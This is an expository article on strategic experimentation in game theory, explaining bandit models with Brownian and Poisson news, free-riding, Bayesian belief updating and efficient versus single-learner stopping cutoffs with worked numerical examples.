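# Strategic Experimentation with Brownian and Poisson Learning: How the Direction and Size of News Decide Who Experiments and When Learning Stops

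## A safe option, an uncertain option and several learners

Strategic experimentation is a topic in game theory about several people or organisations who can each try an option of unknown quality and who learn from one another's results as well as their own. Whoever tries the option usually gives something up, while the results are useful to everyone who sees them. Economists study how much such a group experiments, who does the experimenting and when it stops.

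*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) uses oil exploration as an example. Several companies can drill in an old field whose yield they know, or at an unexplored site that may hold more oil than the old field or none at all. A company that moves rigs to the new site gives up output from the old one. If any company strikes oil at the new site, all of them know the site is good and move there. If the wells stay dry, all of them become more pessimistic about the site, including those that have not drilled there. In the paper's other example, health authorities in different jurisdictions can give a new drug to some, all or none of their patients, and the drug is either much better than the established one or little better than a placebo. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) adds the examples of firms in a research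 joint venture and academics writing a paper together.

### The model

The standard model is a "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses between two arms without knowing how well one of them pays. In the strategic version, as Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) describe it in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, several players each have a copy of the same machine, so each can learn from the others' pulls.

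*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives a formulation that covers several of the main models. At every moment, each of N players uses either a safe arm, which pays a known amount s per unit of time, or a risky arm, which pays on average m₁ per unit of time if it is good and m₀ if it is bad. The payoffs satisfy m₀ < s < m₁, so a player who knew whether the risky arm was good would use it if it was and use the safe arm otherwise. Whether the risky arm is good or bad is the *state*. Chance determines the state at the start, and it never changes and is the same for all players.

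Risky payoffs fluctuate around their average, so a short trial need not reveal the state. The fluctuations are independent across players, so two players who try the risky arm for a month produce two separate pieces of evidence. All players see all choices and payoffs. They discount future payoffs at a common rate r, so a payoff that arrives t units of time from now counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. Economists usually multiply the discounted total by r, so that a player who takes the safe payoff forever has a total of s.

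Depending on the model, players see the risky arm produce a continuous noisy stream (Brownian news), occasional lump-sum gains that come more often if the arm is good (breakthroughs), or occasional losses that come more often if it is bad (breakdowns).

Each player holds a *belief* p, the probability that the risky arm is good. Players update it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the arm is good by the ratio of the new evidence's probability if the arm is good to its probability if the arm is bad. Suppose the odds are even, a good arm has a 30 per cent chance of a success within a month, and a bad arm never has one. A month without success then has probability 0.7 if the arm is good and 1 if it is bad, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.7 and the belief falls from 0.50 to about 0.41. Because the players start with the same belief and see the same evidence, they all have the same p,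 including any who have never used the risky arm.

At belief p the risky arm has an expected current payoff of

m(p) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀,

and a player who uses it instead of the safe arm gives up

c(p) = s − m(p)

per unit of time. This is the *opportunity cost* of the risky arm. It falls in a straight line as p rises and reaches zero at

(s − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀),

the *myopic cutoff*. Someone who cared only about the present would use the risky arm above this belief and the safe arm below it. In a numerical example that Hörner and colleagues use, s = 1, m₁ = 1.6 and m₀ = 0.3, which puts the myopic cutoff at about 0.54. At a belief of 0.5 the risky arm costs 0.05 per unit of time; at 0.4 it costs 0.18. If a bad arm pays nothing, as in the oil example, the cutoff is simply s/m₁.

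At beliefs above the myopic cutoff, the choice is easy because the risky arm has the higher expected current payoff and also provides information. The choice is harder below the cutoff, where a player who experiments expects to earn less now than the safe arm would give.

### Why anyone pays to learn, and why others would rather watch

A forward-looking player keeps experimenting below the myopic cutoff because the choice is reversible. If the evidence is bad, the player returns to the safe arm after a small, brief loss, and if it is good, the player keeps the better arm permanently. A trial can therefore be worthwhile even when the risky arm has the lower expected payoff today.

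Suppose the payoffs are the same, but one period on the risky arm reveals the state for certain, a much simpler assumption than in any of the published models. Take a player so impatient that this one period weighs as much as the whole future after it. At a belief of 0.4, the player expects to earn 0.18 less during the trial than on the safe arm. With probability 0.4 the arm is good, and the player then earns 0.6 more than the safe payoff ever after, an expected gain of 0.24. The gain exceeds the loss, so the trial is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile down to a belief of about 0.37, well below the myopic cutoff of 0.54, and the limit would be lower still for a more patient player. Noisier evidence makes each trial worth less, but the option to quit is still valuable.

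Suppose four more players watch the trial. At a belief of 0.4, the player who runs it still gives up 0.18, but the trial is now worth 0.24 to each of the five players. The player who runs it gains 0.06 on balance and each spectator gains 0.24, so everyone wants the trial to be run, but by someone else. At a belief of 0.3, the player who runs it would give up 0.31 for a benefit of 0.18, so no one will run it, even though it would be worth 0.90 to the five together.

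*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) describes information as a public good in this setting. One player's use of a result doesn't reduce what the others can learn from it, and because results are public, no one can keep the others from using them. People tend to supply too little of such goods because each supplier bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

Experimentation differs from a one-off public good, such as a lighthouse, because experiments come one after another and today's result changes what the other players will want to do tomorrow. A player may therefore experiment partly in the hope that a good result will bring the others back to the risky arm, where they will produce more information. Bolton and Harris called this the *encouragement effect* and identified an opposing *free-rider effect*, the temptation to let others experiment. The relative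 strength of the two effects depends a great deal on the kind of news.

### Strategies, equilibrium and the planner

A player could let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far, including who drilled, who held back and in what order. Most of the literature rules this out by allowing only *Markov strategies* in the game. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines these as strategies that depend only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In the bandit game the belief p captures all such events because, as Keller and colleagues point out, the other players' choices affect a player's payoff only by changing the belief. A Markov strategy therefore assigns a choice to every value of p.

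Many of the models let a player divide each unit of time or money between the arms, much as a health authority can give the new drug to a fifth of its patients. In the five-player example above, at a belief of 0.4, any one player would rather watch if all of them try the risky arm, because four of the trials are wasted, and would rather try it if all of them watch, because nobody learns anything. When the players have to behave alike, only a division between the arms can leave all of them content.

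A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a set of Markov strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy, whatever the initial belief. Maskin and Tirole defend the concept on the grounds that it often reduces a large number of possible equilibria to a few, prescribes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and disregards past events that no longer affect payoffs.

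In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players must act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief, even if someone shirked in one and nobody did in the other. They therefore cannot punish the shirking itself, which is a drawback for a study of free-riding. Hörner and colleagues argue that much of the inefficiency reported in the literature comes from this restriction and would shrink, or in some cases vanish, without it. Their argument is strong enough that any result about Markov perfect equilibrium should be read with the restriction in mind.

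To say that a group experiments too little, one needs a standard. The usual one is an imaginary *planner* who chooses for all N players and maximises their average payoff. The planner has the same information as the players and the same impatience, but counts the benefit of each experiment to everybody. Two equations show the difference. Let b(p, v) stand for the benefit that one player's use of the risky arm brings, through information alone, to any single player whose future prospects at each belief are given by the function v. If K players use the risky arm, the planner's value satisfies

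v(p) = s + max over K of K·[b(p, v) − c(p)/N].

For an individual player, with L of the others on the risky arm and k the player's own use of it (1 for full use, 0 for none), the equation is

v(p) = s + L·b(p, v) + max over k of k·[b(p, v) − c(p)].

The middle term, L·b(p, v), is the benefit the player gets from the others' experiments without bearing their cost. The planner and the individual differ in the bracketed terms. The planner compares b with c(p)/N, because the average player gets the full benefit of one experiment but bears only 1/N of its cost, while the individual compares b with all of c(p).

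If the planner's bracket is positive, everyone should use the risky arm; otherwise, nobody needs to. The efficient policy therefore puts all players on the risky arm above a single *efficient cutoff* and on the safe arm below it. Self-interested players with Markov strategies cannot reproduce this policy. Close to the efficient cutoff, an additional experiment is worth hardly more than c(p)/N to each player, so a player who bears the whole of c(p) would rather stop. Keller and colleagues use this argument to prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of their game is inefficient, and the same reasoning applies to the more general payoffs in Hörner and colleagues' model.

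### From one seller to many players

Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) brought the bandit problem into economics. In it, a single seller does not know the demand for a product. Each price is an arm, and the seller learns about demand by charging different prices and seeing who buys. As Loginova and Taylor (2006) summarise in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller should experiment with prices but may never learn the true demand, even under the best policy, because learning costs money. Likewise, a group following the planner's efficient policy will sometimes have bad luck, give up on a good risky arm and never return to it. Efficient players stop when further evidence is no longer worth the payoff they give up to get it, even if they have not learned whether the arm is good.

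A large literature on single learners followed. Bergemann and Välimäki (2006), in *Bandit Problems*, survey it as a study of the trade-off between exploration (trying the arms to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that already looks best). Bolton and Harris extended the problem to several players in 1999, with Brownian news. Their model is hard to solve, and the Poisson models that came next are appealing partly because their mathematics is much simpler. Keller, Rady and Cripps assumed that only a good arm produces breakthroughs, so the first one proves that the arm is good. Keller and Rady then allowed a bad arm to produce breakthroughs too, but less often, and in 2015 they studied breakdowns.

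In all of these models the players see each other's results. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) instead assume that players see who experiments but not the results. This change is enough to produce some equilibria in which the players experiment more than a planner would want, whereas the usual problem is that they experiment too little.

### What there is to explain

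A group can fall short of the planner in either the *intensity* or the *amount* of experimentation, as Keller and colleagues call them. The intensity is the number of players on the risky arm at a given moment, where a player who splits time between the arms counts as a fraction. The amount is the total time all players together spend on the risky arm before they give up without a success. Five companies that drill simultaneously for one year do the same amount of experimentation as one company that drills for five years, and they learn equally much. But the single company takes five times as long, which is worse for impatient players.

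Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players, a discount rate of 1 and news that comes partly as a noisy stream and partly in jumps. A player alone would stop experimenting when the belief falls to about 0.45, while the planner would keep all five experimenting until it falls to 0.27. In the Markov perfect equilibrium in which all five behave alike, they begin to divide their time between the arms at 0.53 and stop experimenting at 0.40. The group therefore persists longer than a lone player would, but it slows down and then stops far earlier than the planner would.

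Those figures apply to one mixture of news. With another, the group may stop at the same belief as a lone learner, or much closer to the planner's. The theory therefore has to establish, for each kind of news, who uses the risky arm once its expected payoff falls below the safe arm's, at what belief the last of them stops, and how the total amount of experimentation compares with the efficient amount.

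## How news and silence move beliefs

In the bandit game, past results affect the players' choices only through the belief p, so predicting when players stop requires knowing how each kind of result moves p. A new oil site, for example, might produce a flow that varies from day to day and an occasional large strike. Cohen and Solan (2009) argue in *Bandit Problems with Lévy Payoff Processes* that payoffs in practice usually have both small random changes and large shocks.

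### The payoff of the risky arm

Hörner and colleagues put both features into one equation. If X is the total that the risky arm has paid a player who uses it all the time, then over a very short time dt it changes by

dX = α dt + σ dZ + h dN.

The term α dt is a steady flow at the rate α. The term σ dZ is noise, where σ sets its size and Z is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. N counts lump sums, each worth h on average. The lump sums arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ, so the chance of one in a short interval of length D is about λD, however long ago the last one came.

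The state determines α and λ, which equal α₁ and λ₁ for a good arm and α₀ and λ₀ for a bad one. The average payoffs are m₁ = α₁ + λ₁h for a good arm and m₀ = α₀ + λ₀h for a bad one. The players know all of these numbers but do not know whether the arm is good or bad. In the five-player example, α₁ = 0.1, α₀ = 0, σ = 1, h = 1.5, λ₁ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2, so the average payoffs are m₁ = 1.6 and m₀ = 0.3.

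The noise σ has to be the same in both states because, as Cohen and Solan point out, a player could otherwise tell a good arm from a bad one instantly. If one divides any stretch of a Brownian path into ever shorter pieces and adds up the squared changes over the pieces, the total approaches σ² times the length of the stretch, so even a very short stretch reveals σ. The average rate α is much harder to learn, because the noise swamps it over short periods.

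### The log-odds formula

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the logarithm of the odds,

ℓ = ln[p/(1 − p)],

because evidence then adds to ℓ the logarithm of the ratio by which it multiplies the odds. The log-odds are zero at a belief of one half, positive above it and negative below.

Suppose one player uses the risky arm for a time t. Let Y be what the arm has paid apart from lump sums. Y has a normal distribution with variance σ²t, and its mean is α₁t if the arm is good and α₀t if it is bad. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities simplifies to

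[(α₁ − α₀)/σ²] · [Y − ½(α₁ + α₀)t].

If α₁ is the higher rate, the continuous payoff is good news when it has averaged more than the midpoint of the two possible rates and bad news when it has averaged less. The factor in front makes a given surplus count for more when the noise is small.

The chance of exactly n lump sums in a time t is e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!. Dividing the value for a good arm by the value for a bad one and taking logarithms gives

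−(λ₁ − λ₀)t + n·ln(λ₁/λ₀).

Each lump sum therefore changes the log-odds by the fixed step ln(λ₁/λ₀), while the passing of time pushes them steadily by −(λ₁ − λ₀) per unit. If lump sums are more frequent on a good arm, the steps go up and the push goes down. The push is the effect of silence, that is, of time in which no lump sum arrives. Altogether,

ℓ(t) = ℓ(0) + [(α₁ − α₀)/σ²]·[Y − ½(α₁ + α₀)t] − (λ₁ − λ₀)t + n·ln(λ₁/λ₀).

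When several players use the risky arm, these contributions add up across players. Who had a success, and when, makes no difference. A player who spends a fifth of each day on the risky arm produces news at a fifth of the full-time rate.

The formula also covers the simpler models. If λ₁ = λ₀, lump sums carry no information and all the learning is Brownian, as in Bolton and Harris. If α₁ = α₀, all the learning comes from lump sums. If a bad arm never produces a lump sum, λ₀ is zero and the step is infinite, so the first lump sum takes the belief to 1, where it stays.

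The size h of the lump sum affects how much the players earn, but it does not appear in the formula. A success worth 1.5 and one worth 1,500 are therefore equally strong evidence if the ratio λ₁/λ₀ is the same.

### How fast a noisy stream informs

The speed of Brownian learning depends on a single number, the *signal-to-noise ratio*

ρ = (α₁ − α₀)²/σ².

Doubling the gap between the two rates, or halving the noise, quadruples this number. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019), which studies a firm's decisions to expand or abandon a project, uses its square root to measure how fast new information arrives.

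The inverse, 1/ρ, is the time it takes for the gap between the expected total payoffs of a good and a bad stream to grow as large as one standard deviation of the noise. In the five-player example, ρ is 0.01, so this takes 100 units of time. The gap is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the standard deviation is √100 = 10. At a discount rate of 1, payoffs that far ahead are worth practically nothing today, and nearly all the useful news comes from the lump sums.

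Over a short time D, Brownian news from a single player changes the belief p by a random amount with a standard deviation of about p(1 − p)√(ρD). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same evidence hardly moves players who are already almost sure.

### A success at a belief of 0.27

For jumps one needs the rate at which players expect lump sums, given that they do not know the state:

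λ(p) = pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀.

After a lump sum, the belief jumps from p to

j(p) = λ₁p/λ(p).

While none arrives, one player's use of the risky arm makes the belief change at the rate −(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p).

Without the weak Brownian stream, and with λ₁ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2, players with belief p = 0.27 expect successes at the rate 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.416. The planner stops at roughly this belief in the five-player example. A success raises the belief to 0.27/0.416, or about 0.65. Silence lowers it from 0.27 at an initial rate of 0.8 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.158 per unit of time.

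A single success multiplies the odds by five. One player would then have to go about two units of time without another success to bring the belief back to 0.27. Five players would need only 0.4 units, because they learn from the lack of success across all five.

On average, the rise in belief at a success and the fall during silence cancel. A success raises the belief by 0.379, and successes come at an expected rate of 0.416 per unit of time, so the average gain is 0.158 per unit of time, which equals the rate at which the belief falls during silence.

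### Why players never expect the belief to move

The cancellation does not depend on the numbers. Suppose a piece of news has probability q₁ if the arm is good and q₀ if it is bad. Players whose current belief is p expect this news with probability pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀, and seeing it changes their belief to pq₁ / (pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀). Multiplying that probability by the new belief gives pq₁. The probabilities q₁ sum to one over all the news that could arrive, so these products sum to p. The average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely the players think each one is, therefore equals today's belief. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

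A player can be almost certain that the belief will soon fall slightly and still be right to expect no change on average, because a rare but large rise offsets the likely fall. In the example, over a tenth of a unit of time, there is a 96 per cent chance that no success arrives and the belief falls by about 0.015. In the other 4 per cent of cases, it rises by about 0.37.

With Brownian news, players expect an average payoff rate of pα₁ + (1 − p)α₀, and only the unexpected part of the payoff moves the belief. The standard name for this part is the *innovation process* (Campbell and Engelund, 2026, *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference*). From the players' viewpoint, it is a Brownian motion with no average movement, so the belief has no average movement either.

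Brownian news leaves the average belief unchanged, but at a belief of 0.27 it lowers the log-odds by an average of (0.5 − 0.27)ρ per unit of time. The log-odds fall because, when the belief is below one half, a drop in it changes them more than a rise of the same size.

The risky arm's expected current payoff m(p) is linear in the belief p, so, like p, it does not change on average as players learn. Giving up current payoff to learn is worthwhile only because players can switch arms when the news is strong enough.

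Every Bayesian belief is a martingale, so its expected change is zero under any kind of news. Campbell and Engelund note that the martingale property does not identify the experiment that generates the beliefs. Depending on the kind of news, the belief may make many small moves in both directions, fall slowly with rare upward jumps, or rise slowly with rare downward jumps.

### Three meanings of "drift"

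The word "drift" can cause confusion here because it has more than one meaning. Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, use it for the average rate of the continuous payoff. They also write that beliefs "drift down" between lump sums, and they call a belief that moves with Brownian news alone "driftless". These uses are all standard and do not contradict each other.

The *drift of the payoff* is α. It belongs to the arm, it never changes, and the players want to find it out.

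The *movement of the belief between jumps* is the effect of silence. In the example, the belief changes by −0.8p(1 − p) per unit of time for each player on the risky arm. Players can calculate this movement in advance, and it is the same whether the arm is good or bad.

Only someone who knows the state sees the *tendency of the belief towards the truth*. In *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) give the example of Alice, who doesn't know the state and expects her belief to stay where it is on average. Carroll knows that the state is good and expects Alice's belief in the good state to rise, because good news is more likely than she thinks.

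At p = 0.27 in the example, Carroll expects successes at a rate of 1, while Alice expects them at a rate of 0.416. He therefore expects Alice's belief to gain 0.379 per unit of time from successes and lose 0.158 from silence, a net rise of about 0.22. If he knew instead that the arm was bad, he would expect a net fall of about 0.08. Alice gives the rise a weight of 0.27 and the fall a weight of 0.73, so she expects no net change in her belief.

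Even when the arm is good and the belief tends upwards, the belief falls whenever no success arrives. A company at a good site grows more pessimistic most of the time, but a few strikes raise its belief by more than the waits between them lower it.

Hart and Rinott add a caution for cases with more than two states. In one example with three equally likely states, Alice wants to know whether the true state is one of the two "good" ones. Carroll knows which of the two it is, and he expects Alice to become less confident that the state is good, because that particular state tends to produce signals that look bad. This cannot happen when there is only one good state and one bad state.

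The tendency towards the truth is easiest to measure in log-odds. If the arm is good, one player's experiments change them on average by

ρ/2 − (λ₁ − λ₀) + λ₁·ln(λ₁/λ₀)

per unit of time. If it is bad, the average change is

−ρ/2 − (λ₁ − λ₀) + λ₀·ln(λ₁/λ₀).

With the example's jump rates, and without the stream, these come to about +0.81 and −0.48. A stream with ρ = 0.01 would add only 0.005 in the right direction in each case. Keller and Rady prove that the average change is always positive for a good arm and negative for a bad one, and that the belief approaches the truth exponentially fast as long as information keeps coming. A free background signal ensures this in their game, but in the standard game news stops when everybody turns to the safe arm.

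### When the jumps are bad news

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a new machine that fails from time to time, at a cost to its user. A bad machine fails more often than a good one, so λ₀ is now the larger rate. The log-odds formula still holds, but the step ln(λ₁/λ₀) is now negative and the push −(λ₁ − λ₀) is positive, so the odds that the machine is good fall at each failure and rise during silence.

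If the rates in the example are swapped, a good machine fails at rate 0.2 and a bad one at rate 1. At p = 0.27, silence now raises the belief by 0.158 per unit of time, the same speed at which it lowered the belief before. A breakdown cuts the belief by 0.201, to about 0.07. Players expect breakdowns at rate 0.784, so the expected fall from breakdowns is 0.784 × 0.201, or about 0.158 per unit of time, which offsets the rise during silence. If a good machine never fails, one breakdown takes the belief to zero.

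The average change in players' beliefs is zero whether they are waiting for breakthroughs or breakdowns. But they mostly become more pessimistic while waiting for breakthroughs and more optimistic while waiting for breakdowns, which strongly affects the belief at which they stop experimenting.

Whether a jump is good news depends on which kind of arm produces it more often, and not on whether it is a gain or a loss. In an example that Keller and Rady give in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, lump sums arrive equally often in both states but differ in size:

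| Lump sum | Probability if the arm is good | Probability if the arm is bad |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| +5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| +10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average lump sum is a gain of 1 from a good arm and a loss of 2 from a bad arm. But a gain of 10, the best possible result, is three times as likely from a bad arm, so it lowers the belief that the arm is good from 0.5 to 0.25. A loss of 5 raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.75. Silence has no effect here because lump sums arrive at the same total rate from good and bad arms.

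Most models exclude such cases. In *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes* (Cohen and Solan, 2014), the size of a jump may carry information, but jumps of every size, including losses, must be at least as frequent on a good arm as on a bad one, so no jump can be bad news. This assumption helps to give the model's single learner a simple cutoff rule, but it excludes arms whose largest gains are bad news.

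### What can happen in a short time

Brownian news and jumps differ most over short intervals. For a fair comparison, the Brownian stream here has a ρ of about 1.54, which gives the belief the same variance per unit of time at p = 0.27 as the breakthroughs in the example. With this match, neither source is obviously more informative over a long period.

Over an interval of length D, Brownian news typically moves the belief by an amount proportional to the square root of D. The size of a Poisson jump depends on the current belief, not on D, but the chance of a jump is proportional to D. If the interval is a hundred times shorter, the typical Brownian movement is ten times smaller and a jump is a hundred times less likely.

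The table applies this to good news from one player's experiment. The average rise counts every outcome other than an upward movement as zero.

| Length of the interval | Brownian: chance of a rise | Brownian: average rise | Breakthroughs: chance of a rise | Breakthroughs: average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about one half | 0.0098 | 0.4% | 0.0016 |
| 0.0001 | about one half | 0.00098 | 0.004% | 0.000016 |

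In the longer interval, the average rise from Brownian news is about six times as large as that from breakthroughs. In the shorter one, it is more than sixty times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks. The same is true of the falls, because they must balance the rises.

The payoff a player saves by skipping a short experiment is also proportional to D. As D shrinks, this saving therefore falls as fast as the chance of a breakthrough but much faster than the typical Brownian movement. Hörner and colleagues show that this difference affects whether the threat of punishment can keep players from free-riding.

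## When a single learner and a planner stop

Finding the beliefs at which a lone learner and a planner stop experimenting requires quantifying the value of the news.

### What one experiment is worth

Let v(p) be the payoff a player can expect at belief p, on the scale where the safe arm forever is worth s. If one player uses the risky arm for a short time, the news moves the belief, and v changes with it. The informational benefit b(p, v) is the expected change in v per unit of time, divided by the discount rate r. The division puts a lasting gain in v on the same scale as a payoff received now. Hörner and colleagues write the benefit as a sum of three terms:

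b(p, v) = (ρ/2r)·p²(1 − p)²·v″(p) − [(λ₁ − λ₀)/r]·p(1 − p)·v′(p) + [λ(p)/r]·[v(j(p)) − v(p)].

The term with v″ comes from Brownian news. Small rises and falls in the belief are equally likely, so their effects on v cancel unless v is curved. If v curves upwards, a rise adds slightly more to v than an equal fall takes away, and the difference is proportional to the variance of changes in the belief, ρp²(1 − p)² per unit of time.

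The v′ term is the fall in v as the belief declines while no breakthrough arrives, and the last term is the expected gain from a breakthrough.

If v were a straight line, the three terms would add up to zero. The option to switch arms makes v curved, which gives news its value.

### The cutoff formula

Where experimentation is worthwhile, the planner's equation,

v(p) = s + max over K of K·[b(p, v) − c(p)/N],

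has its maximum at K = N and becomes v(p) = m(p) + N·b(p, v). Its solution has the form

v(p) = m(p) + C·(1 − p)·[(1 − p)/p]^μ.

Here m(p) is the expected payoff from using the risky arm forever, whatever happens, and the rest is the value of being able to quit. This option value is close to zero when the players are almost sure that the arm is good, and it grows as they become more pessimistic. If one substitutes the option value into b, each term turns out to be a multiple of the option value itself, and the equation holds if μ is the positive solution μ_N of

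(ρ/2)·μ(μ + 1) + (λ₁ − λ₀)·μ + λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^μ − λ₀ = r/N.

Two conditions then determine C and the cutoff. At the cutoff v must equal s, and it must have no kink there, a condition known as *smooth pasting*. They give

p*_N = μ_N(s − m₀) / [(μ_N + 1)(m₁ − s) + μ_N(s − m₀)].

This is the single-agent cutoff when N = 1 and the efficient cutoff when there are more players. Cohen and Solan proved the single-agent result for a much wider class of payoff processes, including those with jumps of many sizes.

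The formula is easier to read in odds:

p*_N/(1 − p*_N) = [μ_N/(μ_N + 1)] · [(s − m₀)/(m₁ − s)].

The first factor, always less than one, measures how far below the myopic cutoff it is worth experimenting. It depends only on the news, the discount rate and the number of players. The second factor is the odds at the myopic cutoff, which depend only on payoffs. Cohen and Solan point out this separation, in which a single number, μ, summarises everything about the news that matters for the decision. μ is small, and the cutoff low, when the news is informative or the learner is patient.

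For purely Brownian news, the equation for μ is quadratic, and μ_N = ½[√(1 + 8r/(Nρ)) − 1]. For conclusive breakthroughs, where only a good arm has successes, at rate λ, μ_N = r/(Nλ).

### Five players as one patient learner

The number of players enters these equations only through r/N. A planner with five players and a discount rate of 1 therefore stops at the same belief as a lone learner with a discount rate of 0.2.

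The reason is that N players together produce as much news in one unit of time as one player does in N units. If we measure time by the amount of experimentation, each unit takes the group only 1/N of a calendar unit, so the group discounts payoffs at the rate r/N per unit of experimentation. Otherwise, the average member of the group faces the same problem as a lone learner, with the same payoffs from each arm and the same news per unit of experimentation.

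A larger group should therefore keep experimenting until its belief falls to a lower level, as a more patient learner would. As N grows without limit, r/N and μ_N go to zero, and so does the efficient cutoff.

### Conclusive breakthroughs

Suppose the discount rate and the safe payoff are both 1. A good arm produces successes worth 2 at rate 1, and a bad arm produces nothing. The average payoffs are then m₁ = 2 and m₀ = 0, so the myopic cutoff is 1/2.

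In this case one can find the cutoff without the general formula. At the belief where experimentation stops, v is flat, so the silence term in b is zero and only the chance of a success remains. Players expect a success at rate p, and it permanently raises their payoff from 1 to 2, so b = p. An experiment lowers the expected current payoff by 1 − 2p, and the average member of the group bears 1/N of that loss. The planner therefore stops when p = (1 − 2p)/N, which gives p = 1/(N + 2). A lone learner stops at 1/3 and a planner with five players at 1/7.

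Starting from a belief of 1/2, the lone learner gives up after ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time without a success. The planner stops after a total of ln 6 (about 1.79) units, which five players complete in 0.36 units of calendar time. The lone learner wrongly abandons a good arm with probability 1/2 and the group with probability 1/6, because these are the chances that a good arm produces no success during the trial.

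A Brownian arm with the same average payoffs and ρ = 1 also gives a lone learner a cutoff of 1/3. But a planner with five players would stop at about 0.19 on the Brownian arm, compared with 0.14 on the arm with conclusive breakthroughs. Five times as much news reduces μ from 1 to 0.2 with conclusive breakthroughs, but only to 0.31 with Brownian news.

### Conclusive breakdowns

In the bad-news case, each jump is a breakdown that costs h = 2. A good risky machine never breaks down and costs nothing, while a bad one breaks down at rate λ = 1. The safe machine costs s = 1 per unit of time. Players want to keep their costs low, and p is still the probability that the risky machine is good.

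Keller and Rady, in *Breakdowns*, derive the planner's cutoff by costing one simple plan: everyone uses the risky machine until the first breakdown, and then everyone switches to the safe one permanently. If the machine is good, the plan costs nothing. If it is bad, the first breakdown among N players comes after a random time with an average of 1/(Nλ), and discounting reduces costs at that time by an average factor of Nλ/(r + Nλ). The breakdown costs the average player rh/N on the per-unit scale, and the safe machine costs s from then on. The expected cost is therefore

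(1 − p) · [Nλ/(r + Nλ)] · (rh/N + s).

For one learner, this is (1 − p) × 1/2 × 3, which is less than the safe cost of 1 if p is above 1/3. For five players, it is (1 − p) × 5/6 × 7/5, which is less than 1 if p is above 1/7. These are the same cutoffs as with breakthroughs.

In both cases the odds at the efficient cutoff are r/(r + Nλ) times the myopic odds, so the efficient cutoffs coincide whenever the myopic cutoffs and the rates of news do, not just for these numbers. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, explain why. Suppose that a good arm produces conclusive good news, and add conclusive bad news that arrives a little less often. Silence still makes the learner more pessimistic, so a learner at the cutoff is about to quit anyway, and bad news would not change that decision. The cutoff therefore stays the same, even if the two kinds of news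 arrive almost equally often. The same argument works when good news is added to bad news, because good news would only confirm the learner's decision to continue. Both cases therefore have the same cutoff as an arm on which good and bad news arrive at the same rate.

What happens after the trial begins is very different, as the table shows for a lone learner who starts at a belief of 1/2.

| | Breakthroughs | Breakdowns |
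|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Belief during silence | falls | rises |
| End of the trial | after 0.69 units of time without a success | at the first breakdown |
| Chance of abandoning a good arm | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average time on a bad arm | 0.69 | 1 |
| Expected gain over the safe arm | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In both columns, a good arm gains 1 per unit of time relative to the safe arm, and a bad arm loses 1. The trial is worth twice as much with breakdowns because the learner never gives up a good arm, despite spending longer on a bad one.

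### When a single jump does not settle the matter

Suppose that a bad arm also has successes, at rate 0.2 compared with 1 for a good arm, and that each success is worth 1.5. The safe payoff and the discount rate are again 1. The average payoffs are m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 0.3, and the myopic cutoff is about 0.583.

The equation for μ becomes 0.8μ + 0.2 × 0.2^μ − 0.2 = 1/N. It has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives μ ≈ 1.48 for one learner and μ ≈ 0.36 for five. The cutoffs are 0.455 and 0.270, respectively.

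At these values, the payoff given up by experimenting equals the expected gain. At a belief of 0.455, a lone learner gives up 0.154 per unit of time. Successes arrive at an expected rate of 0.564, and each would raise the belief to 0.807, where the learner's prospects are worth 1.273, or 0.273 more than the safe arm. The expected gain per unit of time is therefore 0.564 × 0.273 = 0.154, the same as the amount given up.

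At a belief of 0.270, an experiment gives up 0.376 in expected payoff, more than twice as much, but only 0.075 per member in a group of five. Successes arrive at an expected rate of 0.416, and each one raises the belief to 0.649, where each member's prospects are worth 0.180 more than the safe arm. The expected gain per member is therefore 0.075, which again equals the payoff given up.

The five-player example of Hörner and colleagues adds a weak Brownian stream to the same jumps. They report cutoffs of 0.45 and 0.27, which fit a good arm that pays 1.5 per unit of time. Their parameters imply a payoff of 1.6, for which the formula gives about 0.41 and 0.23.

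The martingale property also shows how often such a group gives up on a good arm. The belief either falls to the cutoff p*, where news stops, with probability S, or approaches 1. The average final belief is therefore S·p* + (1 − S), which must equal the starting belief. From a belief of 1/2, S is 0.92 for the lone learner and 0.69 for the planner's group. Because players always abandon a bad arm eventually, these figures imply that a lone learner abandons a good arm 83 per cent of the time and the group 37 per cent. In general, the chance of abandoning a good arm is the odds at the cutoff divided by the odds at the start.

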